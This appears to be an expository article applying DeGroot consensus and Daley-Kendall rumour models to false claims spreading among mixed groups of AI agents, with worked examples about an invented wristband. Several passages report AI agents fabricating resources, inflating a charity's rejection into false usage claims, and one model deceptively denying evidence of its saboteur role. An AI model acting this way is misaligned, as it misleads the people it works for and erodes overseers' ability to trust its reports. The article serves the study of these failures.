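# Rumour and consensus models applied to false claims in mixed groups of AI agents

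## The question, and what diversity among agents can mean

Rumour models and consensus models describe mathematically how a claim moves through a population. D. J. Daley and D. G. Kendall published the classical rumour model in 1964 and 1965, and the statistician Morris DeGroot published the classical consensus model in 1974. They were writing about people, but researchers now apply the same kind of model to groups of AI agents. An agent here is a language model, such as Claude or GPT, that reads and writes messages and runs with its own instructions and context (the text in front of it at a given moment). Some agents also have a memory and tools such as web search.

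When agents work together, one agent can accept another's mistake as fact. Many of these groups are heterogeneous deployments, meaning that their agents run on different models, play different roles or consult different sources. Whether this diversity protects the group against false claims depends on how the agents differ and on what they do with one another's messages.

### Where different agents already meet

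Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topic forums and comment and vote on one another's posts, while humans can only watch. The agents use OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the owner's computer and calls an outside language model. That model may be Claude, GPT or Gemini, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), and *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) adds Mistral and DeepSeek. Owners shape their agents through text files, including one named SOUL.md, which stay on the owner's computer, where Moltbook cannot access them.

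Moltbook had 2.85 million registered agents on 3 March 2026, but far fewer seem to be active. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, traced more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments to about 185,000 active agents. When Meta announced in March that it was buying the company, the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026), recalled early doubts about how authentic the posts were. It is also unclear whether the agents really converse, since *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open the possibility that the site is mostly "a social-media-shaped surface without sustained exchange". Moltbook is good evidence that large mixed populations exist, but much weaker evidence about how beliefs spread in them.

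The AI Village is smaller, and outsiders can follow it more closely. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks AI capabilities, has run it since April 2025, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Each agent has its own computer, and they all share a group chat and work towards goals such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that by 2026 it had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day.

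### How a claim gets from one agent to another

The simplest channel is a direct message, such as a chat line, an email or a comment under a post. It reaches only its recipients, so it matters who can write to whom. An agent can also leave a claim in a shared document, such as a Google Doc, and another agent can pick it up days later, when nobody is around to ask where it came from.

Stored memory is also a channel, carrying claims from an agent to its own later sessions. Village agents stop after 40 actions to decide what to add to their memory file, and they condense the file when it grows too long. Kozobarich observed that this process tends to keep conclusions and drop the doubts attached to them. In one case, the charity Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated email turning down a web tool the agents had built to check eligibility for benefits. The agents recorded the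 reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling prospective partners that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

A claim can spread through web search between agents that have no direct link, because any agent with a search tool may find a page that another agent has published. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test environment that combines messages, private memory and a simulated web. An agent that accepts a claim also publishes an article supporting it, which later appears in other agents' search results, where one agent's opinion becomes evidence for the others.

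Something close to the first step of that loop has happened on the real web. For an investigation broadcast in March 2026, reporters at China Media Group invented a smart wristband, the "Apollo-9", and used a marketing service to publish more than a dozen promotional articles about it. Within hours, two mainstream AI models were recommending it, China Daily reported. The advertised features included "quantum-entanglement sensors" and, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), a "black hole-level battery life". The wristband is a convenient test claim for the rest of this section because it does not exist and an agent could in principle find that out.

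### Hearing, accepting and agreeing

Suppose five agents have to establish whether the Apollo-9 exists. An agent has heard the claim that it exists once the claim is in its context, and has accepted the claim once it treats it as true. The group has reached consensus when all the agents hold the same belief, or nearly the same. People who talk about misinformation "spreading" often confuse these, though they can differ greatly. An agent that reads an advertisement for the Apollo-9 and answers that it can find no manufacturer has heard and even repeated the claim without accepting it.

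An agent can also accept a claim without stating it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having adopted a falsehood if its output states or implies the falsehood, or if its conclusion would not hold without it. Repeating the wording alone does not count, nor does explicitly rejecting the claim. By this rule, an agent that ranks the Apollo-9 second in a table of wristbands by price has adopted the claim that it exists, even if the agent never discusses whether it does.

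Yu and colleagues have every agent report in each round whether it accepts the claim, rejects it or is uncertain. A reported stance is only a stand-in for belief, but it can be counted. Their acceptance rate is the share of agents accepting the claim among those that nobody instructed to promote it. They also compute a unanimity rate, the share of claims that every one of those agents accepts. The same acceptance rate can occur with very different unanimity rates. Suppose ten false claims are each put to a group of five such agents. If four agents in every group accept, the acceptance rate is 80% and the unanimity rate is zero. If all five agents accept eight of the claims and none accept the other two, both rates are 80%. In the first case, every group still contains an agent that has not accepted the claim and could warn the others.

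The problem is false consensus, meaning agreement on a false claim, rather than agreement itself. Five agents that all conclude there is no such wristband have reached consensus and are right, and a group that could never settle a question of fact would be of little use. False consensus does more harm than five separate errors would, because no agent dissents and prompts the others to check again, and because the agents may treat their own agreement as a reason to believe the claim. In the Village, Kozobarich writes, "consensus has gravity". Agents there once imagined a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them that it did not exist, they took the correction for gaslighting. One of the agents later wrote in a history of the Village that they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

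Researchers define false consensus in different ways. Xie and colleagues say it occurs when the average level of adoption passes a set threshold and stays above it for a set number of rounds. This definition is looser than unanimity, but its duration requirement excludes temporary confusion.

### Three ways for agents to differ

The five agents and their wristband can be set up in three quite different ways, and each would earn the label "diverse".

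With model diversity, the agents run on different language models, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral. They get the same instructions and search results, but they differ in what they learned in training and in how they weigh a page of marketing copy. This helps the group if one model rejects a claim about quantum-entanglement sensors that the others accept, but not if the articles are good enough to convince all five.

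Persona diversity means giving agents that run on the same model different roles or starting opinions. For instance, all five agents might run on GPT, but one is told to act as an engineer, another as a bargain hunter, another as a doctor, and so on. Alternatively, each might be assigned a different initial opinion about the product. The agents will probably ask different questions, but they have the same knowledge and blind spots because the same network produces every answer.

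With source diversity, the agents may be identical in model and role, but they look at different evidence. One reads the promotional articles, while the others search a company register, a retailer's catalogue, a patent database and a forum for owners of such devices. Together they hold information that no single agent has. The agent that found nothing in the company register has the decisive evidence, so the group's conclusion depends on whether that agent reports the empty result and whether the other four give it any weight.

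A group can have one of these kinds of diversity without the others. Five models from five makers that all search the same doctored web have model diversity but hardly any source diversity. The two models that recommended the Apollo-9 were in roughly this position. On Moltbook, these all vary at once, because owners choose different models, write different personalities and give their agents access to different private files. If a false claim died out there, we could not tell which difference had stopped it. Finding out would require experiments that change one kind of diversity and hold the others fixed.

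### Two classical models, and what both leave out

DeGroot's model tracks degrees of belief. Every agent begins with some level of confidence in the claim, and in each round it moves to an average of its own confidence and that of the agents it listens to, weighted by how much it trusts each. An agent that is 90% sure the wristband exists, and that trusts itself and a 30%-sure colleague equally, moves to 60%. Under fairly mild conditions, repeated averaging brings the whole group to a single shared belief. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, treat this as the simplest member of a family of models. Others add stubbornness (a pull back towards the agent's starting opinion) or bias (for a language model, a pull towards the view its training favours). Each term stands for one mechanism, so a researcher can fit the models to real conversations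 and see which mechanisms matter.

Daley and Kendall's model leaves out degrees of belief and tracks who has heard a rumour and who repeats it. Each person is an ignorant (has not heard the rumour), a spreader (is passing it on) or a stifler (knows it but has stopped passing it on). In the original version, which *A Deterministic Approach to the Spread of Rumors* (2024) restates, the population is closed and mixes evenly, and it starts with one spreader among ignorants. A spreader who meets an ignorant turns them into another spreader. A spreader who meets someone who already knows the rumour loses interest and becomes a stifler. The rumour ends when no spreaders remain, and by then some people may still not have heard it. The mathematics comes from the study of epidemics, though rumours do not always behave like epidemics.

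The two models cover different parts of the distinction between hearing, accepting and agreeing. DeGroot's model cannot represent an agent that has never heard the claim. Daley and Kendall's does not distinguish a stifler that believes the rumour from one that thinks it absurd. Neither model has a variable for truth, so both would give the same forecast for a wristband that is really on sale as for the Apollo-9, provided the starting beliefs and meetings were the same.

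Truth therefore has to come from outside, through what the agents know at the start or how ready they are to repeat a claim. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, took the first route. In their model, each agent receives a noisy signal of a true value before the averaging begins. They proved that, when the errors in these signals are independent, a large society converges to the true value if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

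### Why diversity might protect, and why it might not

The first argument that diversity protects a group is that independent mistakes cancel out. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, is the standard version of this argument for majority votes. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five err on the same questions, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single agent. If a well-made fake lowers each agent's accuracy to 40% and their errors are independent, the majority is right only about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single agent. Diversity therefore helps in this way only to the extent that it makes errors less alike, and only when the agents are right more often than not.

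Another reason to mix models is the hope that one will object to another's false claim. Microsoft has built a product feature on this hope. In Researcher, the report-writing agent of Microsoft 365 Copilot, GPT writes a draft and Claude reviews it before the user sees it. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, this is meant to make the report "more reliable and easier to trust". A second mode gives the same question to several models. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) interprets the launch of the two features in March 2026 as a sign that Microsoft values model diversity, with accuracy as the measure.

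There are two reasons to doubt this. Models from different makers learn from much the same text, so their errors may be less independent than one would expect from their different names. The agents can also lose their initial independence by talking to one another. The jury theorem applies to votes cast separately, but agents in a chat read one another's answers before giving their own, and often continue until they agree.

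In 2025 OpenAI's o3, one of the agents in the AI Village, invented a contact list of 93 people for an event the agents were organising. Every other agent came to believe the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* The Village includes models from different companies, but this did not stop the false belief from spreading. Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement". The organisers eventually removed o3 for repeatedly spreading invented information. Tekofsky also warns that such episodes prove only that a behaviour is possible, and notes that the later GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources.

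Agents also don't always stand by an objection once they have made it. During a game of sabotage in the Village, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the public chat that it was a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out at once, but Sonnet 4.5 denied it, even after Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs. Some of the other agents could not find the message and began to doubt the evidence. Sonnet 4.5's confident denial prevailed, and in Kozobarich's account, the agent that had been right apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

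Conversation can shift a group's answer as well as erase differences within it. Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction among language models can magnify individual models' biases, produce new ones or even reverse individual preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size. Five agents that each give the right answer about the wristband when questioned alone may still give the wrong one after an hour in the same chat.

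## DeGroot averaging: why a connected group agrees however mixed it is

Nobody in DeGroot's model lies or miscalculates, but repeated averaging can still lead a group to a false belief, even when most members doubt the claim at first. The agents reach agreement even if they start with different beliefs or trust one another to different degrees.

### The averaging rule

Let x_i(t) stand for agent i's belief in the claim after t rounds of discussion, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Each agent divides one unit of trust between itself and the others. The trust matrix W is the table of these shares: the entry w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's belief, and every row adds up to 1. In each round, every agent moves to the weighted average of the beliefs it hears:

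x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)

For all agents at once, this is x(t+1) = W x(t). Since the weights never change, the beliefs after t rounds are W^t x(0), the starting beliefs multiplied t times by the same table of weights W. Fixed weights are a strong assumption, because an agent that catches a colleague in an error goes on trusting that colleague exactly as much as before.

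The averaging rule predates DeGroot's work. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces it to the social psychologist John French, who in 1956 had each person move to the unweighted mean of the opinions they could see. French wanted to measure social power, a person's ability to steer the group. DeGroot, a statistician, wanted to know how a panel of experts with conflicting probability forecasts could arrive at a single one, and he allowed any weights in the average. His procedure also works when no expert knows what the whole panel thinks, so it suits networks in which each agent reads only some of the messages.

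Averaging can be perfectly rational for one round. Golub and Jackson note that if each agent starts with an independent, normally distributed estimate and weights the others' estimates in proportion to their precision, averaging gives the same result as Bayes' rule. It becomes naive in later rounds, when the agent applies the same weights to beliefs that partly repeat what it has already heard.

### Three agents and a wristband

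Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are discussing whether the Apollo-9 exists. A has read the promotional articles and is 90% confident that it does. B and C each put the chance at 10%. Their trust matrix and starting beliefs are as follows.

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C | Starting belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

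In the first round, A moves to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.74. B moves to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.34, and so does C. Repeating the calculation gives this:

| Round | A | B and C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Limit | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

The gap halves every round. By the third round, B and C think the wristband more likely to exist than not, and the group ends up at 0.58, even though two of the three agents had the right answer at the start. The three starting beliefs average only 0.37, so a group that weighted them equally would still have doubted that the wristband existed.

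### Influence weights

The consensus is 0.58 rather than the plain average of 0.37 because A's starting belief counts for more than B's or C's. Under DeGroot averaging, the consensus is a weighted sum of the starting beliefs, and the influence weights depend only on the trust matrix. Here they are 0.6 for A and 0.2 each for B and C, so the consensus is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

An agent's influence weight is the sum of the trust that every agent, including itself, places in it, with each agent's trust multiplied by that agent's own influence weight. For A, that is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6. In symbols, the row of influence weights s satisfies s = sW, which makes it an eigenvector of the trust matrix W (a set of numbers that changes only in scale when multiplied by the matrix). The weights are defined in terms of one another, but in a group that reaches consensus,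 only one set of weights satisfies the equation and adds up to 1. Golub and Jackson note that Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive from other well-linked pages, uses a similar calculation.

A counts for three times as much as B or C in the consensus, even though B and C each trust themselves twice as much as they trust A. This is because A gives only 0.2 of its trust to the others, while B and C each give away 0.4, most of it to A. An agent can therefore become influential by giving little weight to the others' opinions, even if none of them finds it especially credible.

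The result also depends on which agent holds the false belief. If B had read the promotional articles instead of A, the same three starting beliefs and the same trust matrix would give a consensus of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the group would have rejected the wristband.

### The conditions for consensus

A group is guaranteed to agree if every agent's belief can reach every other agent, directly or through intermediaries, and the group does not fall into a repeating cycle. Golub and Jackson illustrate a cycle with two agents that each adopt the other's last belief entirely. If one starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, they swap beliefs forever. In a connected group, one agent that keeps some weight on its own current belief is enough to prevent this. A language-model agent does so if it rereads its own last message and gives it any weight.

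In a connected group that has not yet agreed, at least one of the agents with the lowest belief listens to a more confident agent, so its belief rises. Likewise, at least one of the most confident agents becomes less confident. An average never lies outside the numbers that go into it, so the lowest belief in the group can never fall and the highest can never rise. The range between them narrows until all the agents agree. If every agent starts below 0.5, averaging therefore cannot take any of them above it, a prediction that experiments can check.

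As Proskurnikov and Tempo note, these conditions for convergence depend on the graph of who hears whom, not on the sizes of the weights. A mixed group therefore agrees as surely as a uniform one. Five models from five makers may have different first impressions of the Apollo-9 and different ideas of whom to believe, but in DeGroot's equation those differences are only different numbers in x(0) and W. They affect where the group converges and how fast, but not whether it does.

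A group can agree even when communication is one-way. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that, if all agents give some weight to their own beliefs, the group will agree as long as at least one agent's belief reaches all the others. However, some agents then have no influence. An agent that reads the group chat but whose messages nobody reads has an influence weight of zero, even if it is the one that searched the company register and found nothing.

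Agreement fails when the group contains two or more closed circles, whose members listen only to one another. Because no messages reach a circle from outside, each settles on its own belief, and an agent outside them that listens to several ends up somewhere in between. If at least one member of each of two circles gives even a little weight to someone in the other, the two circles eventually agree.

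### Speed, and the second-largest eigenvalue

"Eventually" may be a long time. Averaging leaves a group that already agrees where it is, which corresponds to the eigenvalue 1 of the trust matrix. Any pattern of disagreement shrinks, and the most persistent one shrinks in the long run by a factor equal to the size of the second-largest eigenvalue, written |λ2|. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, turn this into a halving time for disagreement:

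halving time = ln 2 / (−ln |λ2|)

In the example the eigenvalues are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the halving time is exactly one round.

Two changes to the trust matrix show that how fast the group agrees and the value it agrees on can vary separately. First, suppose that each agent gives the others a tenth of the weight it did before, so that A's row is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), B's is (0.03, 0.96, 0.01) and C's is (0.03, 0.01, 0.96). The influence weights stay the same and the group still ends up at 0.58, but |λ2| is now 0.95 and disagreement takes about 13.5 rounds to halve. After five rounds, the gap between A and the others would still be 0.62, and an observer who stopped there might conclude that the group was permanently polarised.

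B and C could instead shift some of the trust they give A in the original matrix to each other, so that each gives 0.1 to A, 0.6 to itself and 0.3 to the other. A's row does not change. All three agents then have equal influence, and the consensus falls to 0.37. Disagreement takes about two rounds to halve instead of one. By listening more to each other than to A, the two doubters keep the group from accepting the false claim, and the group still reaches consensus.

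The same thing happens on a larger scale. Golub and Jackson report that groups split into inward-looking factions converge more slowly than cohesive ones. How fast a group converges doesn't show whether its consensus is accurate. If every agent listens only to A, they all adopt A's initial belief after one round. If many agents weight one another equally, they also agree after one round, but under the right conditions their consensus is close to the truth.

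### When the shared belief is true

Golub and Jackson's theorem sets those conditions: the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero, and no agent's influence weight stays large as the group grows. They matter because the error in the consensus is the sum of the agents' individual errors, each multiplied by the agent's influence weight. If the individual errors are also equally variable, the variance of the consensus is the variance of one agent's estimate multiplied by the sum of the squared influence weights. For A, B and C, this sum is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44, compared with 0.33 for three agents with equal influence. Their consensus therefore has the same variance as that of about 2.3 equally influential agents.

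Adding agents helps only if every agent's influence shrinks towards zero. Suppose a coordinator exchanges messages with all the other agents, which do not hear one another, and every agent splits its attention equally between itself and those it hears. Because listening is mutual and attention is split equally, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of agents it listens to, including itself. With five agents, the coordinator has an influence weight of 5/13, or 0.38, and each of the others has 0.15. As the group grows, the coordinator's weight falls towards one third, so even a thousand extra agents would not remove the effect of its mistake.

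Some dominant agents are harder to spot. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, every follower gives the leader a fixed weight, and the leader gives a fixed total weight to the followers. If both weights are 1%, the leader has half the influence however large the group is, even though every follower gives 99% of its weight to its own opinion. In another example, the agents form a line and give most of their weight to the neighbour on their left. If each gives 90% to the left-hand neighbour and 10% to the right-hand one, and the first agent gives the 90% to itself, the first agent has about 89% of the influence in a long line. Counting how many agents listen to it directly would not reveal this, because only one other agent does.

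Golub and Jackson prove that a large group stays accurate if no small set of agents receives vastly more trust than it gives out and no small set trusts only a few agents. The line of agents meets the first condition but not the second, and it still ends up inaccurate.

No choice of trust weights can reduce an error that all the agents share. Since the influence weights add up to 1, a fake that raises every starting belief by 0.3 also raises the consensus by 0.3, regardless of the group's size.

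### Stubborn agents

A fully stubborn agent puts all its weight on its own belief and never changes it. An agent instructed to promote the wristband whatever the others say would be an example. Its row in the trust matrix has a 1 in its own column and zeros elsewhere.

If one agent is fully stubborn and its belief reaches all the others, DeGroot averaging still produces consensus, but on that agent's belief. If A stays at 0.9, B and C rise to 0.9, so in this model a stubborn promoter can bring the whole group to its view. A stubborn sceptic can likewise protect the whole group. If B stays at 0.1 and the other two keep their original weights, all three end up at 0.1, although B had an influence weight of only 0.2 when it updated its belief like the others. Convergence takes longer in this case because A gives B so little weight, and disagreement eventually halves only about every seven rounds.

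If A never moves from 0.9 and B never moves from 0.1, the group cannot reach consensus. C, which trusts A three times as much as it trusts B, settles at 0.7. In general, persuadable agents end up at weighted averages of the stubborn agents' beliefs, and their own starting beliefs no longer affect the result. C would settle at 0.7 even if it had started out certain that the wristband did not exist.

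Real conversations are less orderly than rounds in which everybody updates at once. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010), agents meet in pairs at random times, and each regular agent moves part of the way towards the one it has met. With stubborn agents on both sides, the regular agents never agree, and their beliefs keep fluctuating. In the simplest case, one regular agent meets two stubborn agents equally often, one with belief 0 and the other with belief 1, and moves halfway towards whichever it meets. In the long run, its belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and depends mostly on the last few meetings.

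Each agent's average belief over time is much more stable. In a line of four, with the stubborn agents at the two ends, the regular agents average one third and two thirds, each closer to its stubborn neighbour. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in large, well-mixed networks most regular agents have nearly the same average belief, though their beliefs at any given moment may be far apart. An experimenter studying such a group would need many readings of who accepts the claim, because a single one would be misleading.

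### Partial stubbornness: the Friedkin-Johnsen model

Most agents that resist persuasion do not resist it entirely. In the model of the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, each agent mixes the average it hears with its own starting belief, and does so again in every round:

x(t+1) = (I − Θ) W x(t) + Θ x(0)

Θ lists how stubborn each agent is, from 0 (pure DeGroot averaging) to 1 (no movement), and I is the identity matrix, which leaves beliefs unchanged. A stubborn agent's starting belief keeps influencing it at every update.

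If all three agents in the example put half their weight on their starting beliefs, the beliefs still settle, but A ends at about 0.79 while B and C end at about 0.26. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the general formula for the limit. Each agent's final belief is a weighted average of all the starting beliefs, but each agent has its own set of influence weights instead of sharing one set with the others. A's starting belief makes up 87% of A's final belief but only 20% of B's.

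Anchors preserve disagreement only when agents with different starting beliefs have them. If all three agents put a weight of only 0.1 on their starting beliefs, A ends up at 0.64 and the other two at 0.49. If only A does, all three end up at 0.9, because A is pulled back towards its starting belief in each round and B and C are not. The gap to 0.9 takes about twelve rounds to halve, so the drift might not be noticeable in a short conversation.

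An agent's anchor can differ from the belief it holds when the conversation starts. *Opinion Dynamics*, a 2025 survey, states that in a connected group with at least one stubborn agent, the beliefs converge to the same endpoint from any starting point, and the anchors determine where that endpoint lies. If a language-model agent receives an opinion only once, at the beginning, that opinion can fade like any other starting belief. An opinion that the prompt restates before every message, as in the experiments of Probine and colleagues, is much more like an anchor, and so is evidence that the agent consults again in each round. Two groups with identical starting opinions could therefore end up in quite different places, one agreed and the other divided, because of how often each agent sees its own instructions.

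### Listening only to those who nearly agree

Trust can also depend on what the other agent believes. In the bounded-confidence model of Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, each agent averages only the beliefs that lie within a fixed distance of its own. If that distance is 0.5, A at 0.9 ignores B and C at 0.1, they ignore A, and no agent's belief ever changes. The agents can read all of one another's messages, but they behave like two separate groups.

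A moderate fourth agent, D, can reconnect them if it starts at 0.5, close enough to hear everybody. After one round, A has moved to 0.7, D to 0.4, and B and C to 0.23. All four are now within range of one another, and in the next round they agree on 0.39. In this model, a wider spread of opinions can make agreement more likely if it fills the gap in the middle.

Probine and colleagues use a gentler version, in which the weight on another agent's belief falls smoothly as the difference grows. This slows agreement but does not by itself prevent it, because no weight ever reaches zero. Hegselmann and Krause also proposed a variant in which the truth attracts agents. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018), each agent has a number for the strength of this attraction, which adds to the pull of like-minded agents. An agent that can check the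 company register has this attraction, unlike one that can only read the chat.

### Whether people average in this way

DeGroot's rule is easy to analyse, but it may not describe how people actually reason. The main alternative is that people reason like Bayesians, working out what each neighbour could have known and discounting whatever they have already heard. Small laboratory studies have found support for both views. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, note that Choi, Gale and Kariv found behaviour consistent with Bayesian reasoning in networks of three people. When Corazzini and colleagues had groups of four exchange exact numbers, participants counted some information twice in their final estimates, much as they would under DeGroot's rule.

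Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran a larger test, with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City. They placed people in networks of seven and showed them two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with the colours reversed. They picked a bag at random, and each participant privately received a clue that was right five times out of seven. In every round, participants guessed which bag it was and then saw their neighbours' guesses. A game lasted six rounds on average. Participants earned money if their guess in a randomly chosen round was correct, and the villagers could win nearly a day's wage.

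Participants could pass on only a guess, not how sure they were, so the experiment tested a coarse form of DeGroot's rule in which each person follows the majority of the guesses they see. The informative cases involved clans, the economists' term for sets of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. If all the members of a clan follow the majority and at some point agree, they can never change their minds again, even if they are wrong. Chandrasekhar and colleagues picked out the clans that had agreed on the wrong bag and whose members would later have switched if everyone had been Bayesian. Of these clans, 94.6% stayed wrong in India and 30.3% in Mexico.

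Another comparison used neighbours who saw nothing that the participant couldn't also see. A Bayesian would ignore such a neighbour's changes of mind, but the villagers responded to them 93% of the time and the students 61% of the time. Chandrasekhar and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two types to the full record of guesses and estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. The margins of error are wide, and the villagers' figure is compatible with none of them being Bayesian. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, later corrected one of the theoretical results, about when it is best to copy a better-informed neighbour, and confirmed that the experimental findings and estimates still stood.

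Averaging describes some people well and others only in part. Education or familiarity with such puzzles may explain the difference, but the experiment did not vary the two separately. The percentages are also hard to apply to language models, which may not behave like either the villagers or the students in this respect.

The study's most directly transferable finding is that large groups of DeGroot agents can all reach the truth when they exchange exact beliefs, but whole pockets of the network can get stuck when agents exchange only yes or no. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated majority-following on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, with first clues that were right 60% of the time, and found that roughly 20–25% of people on average got stuck on the wrong answer.

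A, B and C show the same effect. Suppose they keep their trust matrix but report only whether they think the Apollo-9 exists, and each adopts the answer with more trust behind it. A says yes and gives yes a weight of 0.8. B and C say no, and each gives no a weight of 0.7. None of them ever changes its answer, whereas they would have converged on 0.58 if they had reported exact beliefs. Reporting only yes or no keeps B and C at the right answer here, but it would also have kept them at a wrong one.

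## The Daley-Kendall model: how far a claim travels, and what rejection changes

In DeGroot's model, every agent has an opinion about the Apollo-9 before the discussion starts. In a larger population, most agents have never heard of it, and a claim can mislead only the agents it reaches. Daley and Kendall's rumour model predicts how many agents a claim will reach. The original version leaves out disbelief, but it is easy to add, and the extended model then applies to a mixture of credulous and sceptical agents.

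### Three states and two kinds of meeting

Let S, I and R be the shares of ignorants, spreaders and stiflers, the last being agents that know the claim but have stopped passing it on. The letters come from epidemiology, where they stand for susceptible, infectious and recovered, so S is the share of ignorants here. Agents meet at random, and any two are equally likely to meet. In the notation of Ducasse (2026), in *Propagation of opinions on a network*, the shares change at these rates:

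S′ = −αSI

I′ = αSI − βI(I + R)

R′ = βI(I + R)

The term αSI covers meetings between spreaders and ignorants, which turn ignorants into spreaders at rate α. The term βI(I + R) covers meetings between a spreader and an agent that already knows the claim, which make the spreader stop at rate β. Spreaders stop only through these meetings, whereas patients recover from a disease regardless of whom they meet.

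When two spreaders meet in Daley and Kendall's version, both stop spreading the claim. In a simpler version that Maki and Thompson published in 1973, only the one that started the conversation stops. Both versions follow the same equations in large populations, because in Maki and Thompson's version each of the two spreaders can contact the other.

### Why a fifth of the population never hears

Suppose that both rates are 1. The three shares add up to 1, so I + R is the same as 1 − S, and the second equation becomes I′ = I(2S − 1). Dividing it by the first removes time from the calculation:

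dI/dS = −2 + 1/S

If almost everyone is ignorant at the start (S = 1 and I = 0), integrating gives the share of spreaders at every later stage:

I = 2(1 − S) + ln S

The rumour ends when I returns to zero. This happens only at S ≈ 0.203, apart from S = 1, where the rumour never began. About 20.3% of the population never hears the claim, because the last spreaders meet informed agents and stop spreading it before they reach the remaining ignorants.

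The number of spreaders grows while more than half the population is ignorant and shrinks afterwards. At the peak, 1 − ln 2 of the population, or about 30.7%, is spreading the claim. Lebensztayn and Rodriguez (2025), in *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models*, proved that the peak proportion in the random version of the model approaches this value as the population grows.

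The 20.3% figure depends on the stopping rule. Hayes tried to simulate Daley and Kendall's model but mistakenly combined Maki and Thompson's one-way contacts with the rule that both spreaders stop. Lebensztayn, Machado and Rodríguez (2010), in *Limit theorems for a general stochastic rumour model*, calculated that 28.5% never hear the claim under that combination. The spreaders' persistence has a larger effect. If each meeting with an informed agent has a 50% chance of stopping a spreader, only 6% never hear the claim, and if nothing ever stops the spreaders, everyone hears it. A language-model agent instructed to promote a product may keep repeating a claim long after a person would have got bored and stopped.

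Small groups also vary a great deal from one run to the next. Suppose one of five agents starts spreading the claim about the Apollo-9 under Daley and Kendall's rules. Working through every possible order of meetings gives the following chances:

| Agents that never hear | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 14% |

In a small group, as in a large population, about one agent in five never hears the claim on average, but a single run gives a poor estimate of that average. For a population of 10,000, the formulas of Lebensztayn and colleagues give an expected 2,032 agents who never hear the claim, with a standard deviation of only about 56.

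### Why a new claim has no threshold

A disease dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, but a new rumour has no such threshold. At the start, nearly everyone a spreader meets is ignorant, so nearly every meeting creates another spreader and hardly any makes a spreader stop. In the equations, the stopping term multiplies two small numbers, I and I + R, while the spreading term contains only one small number. Even a tiny initial share of spreaders in the equations therefore sets off a rumour that reaches a substantial part of the population, which Ducasse calls a "hair-trigger effect".

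The rates still determine how far the claim gets. For any α and β, the share that never hears solves

(1 + α/β)(1 − S) + ln S = 0

Epidemiologists use the same equation for the final size of an epidemic, with the basic reproduction number (the number of people one patient infects when everyone is susceptible) in place of 1 + α/β. Unlike a reproduction number, which can be below 1, 1 + α/β is always above 1. Even if α is a tenth of β, the claim reaches 17.6% of the population.

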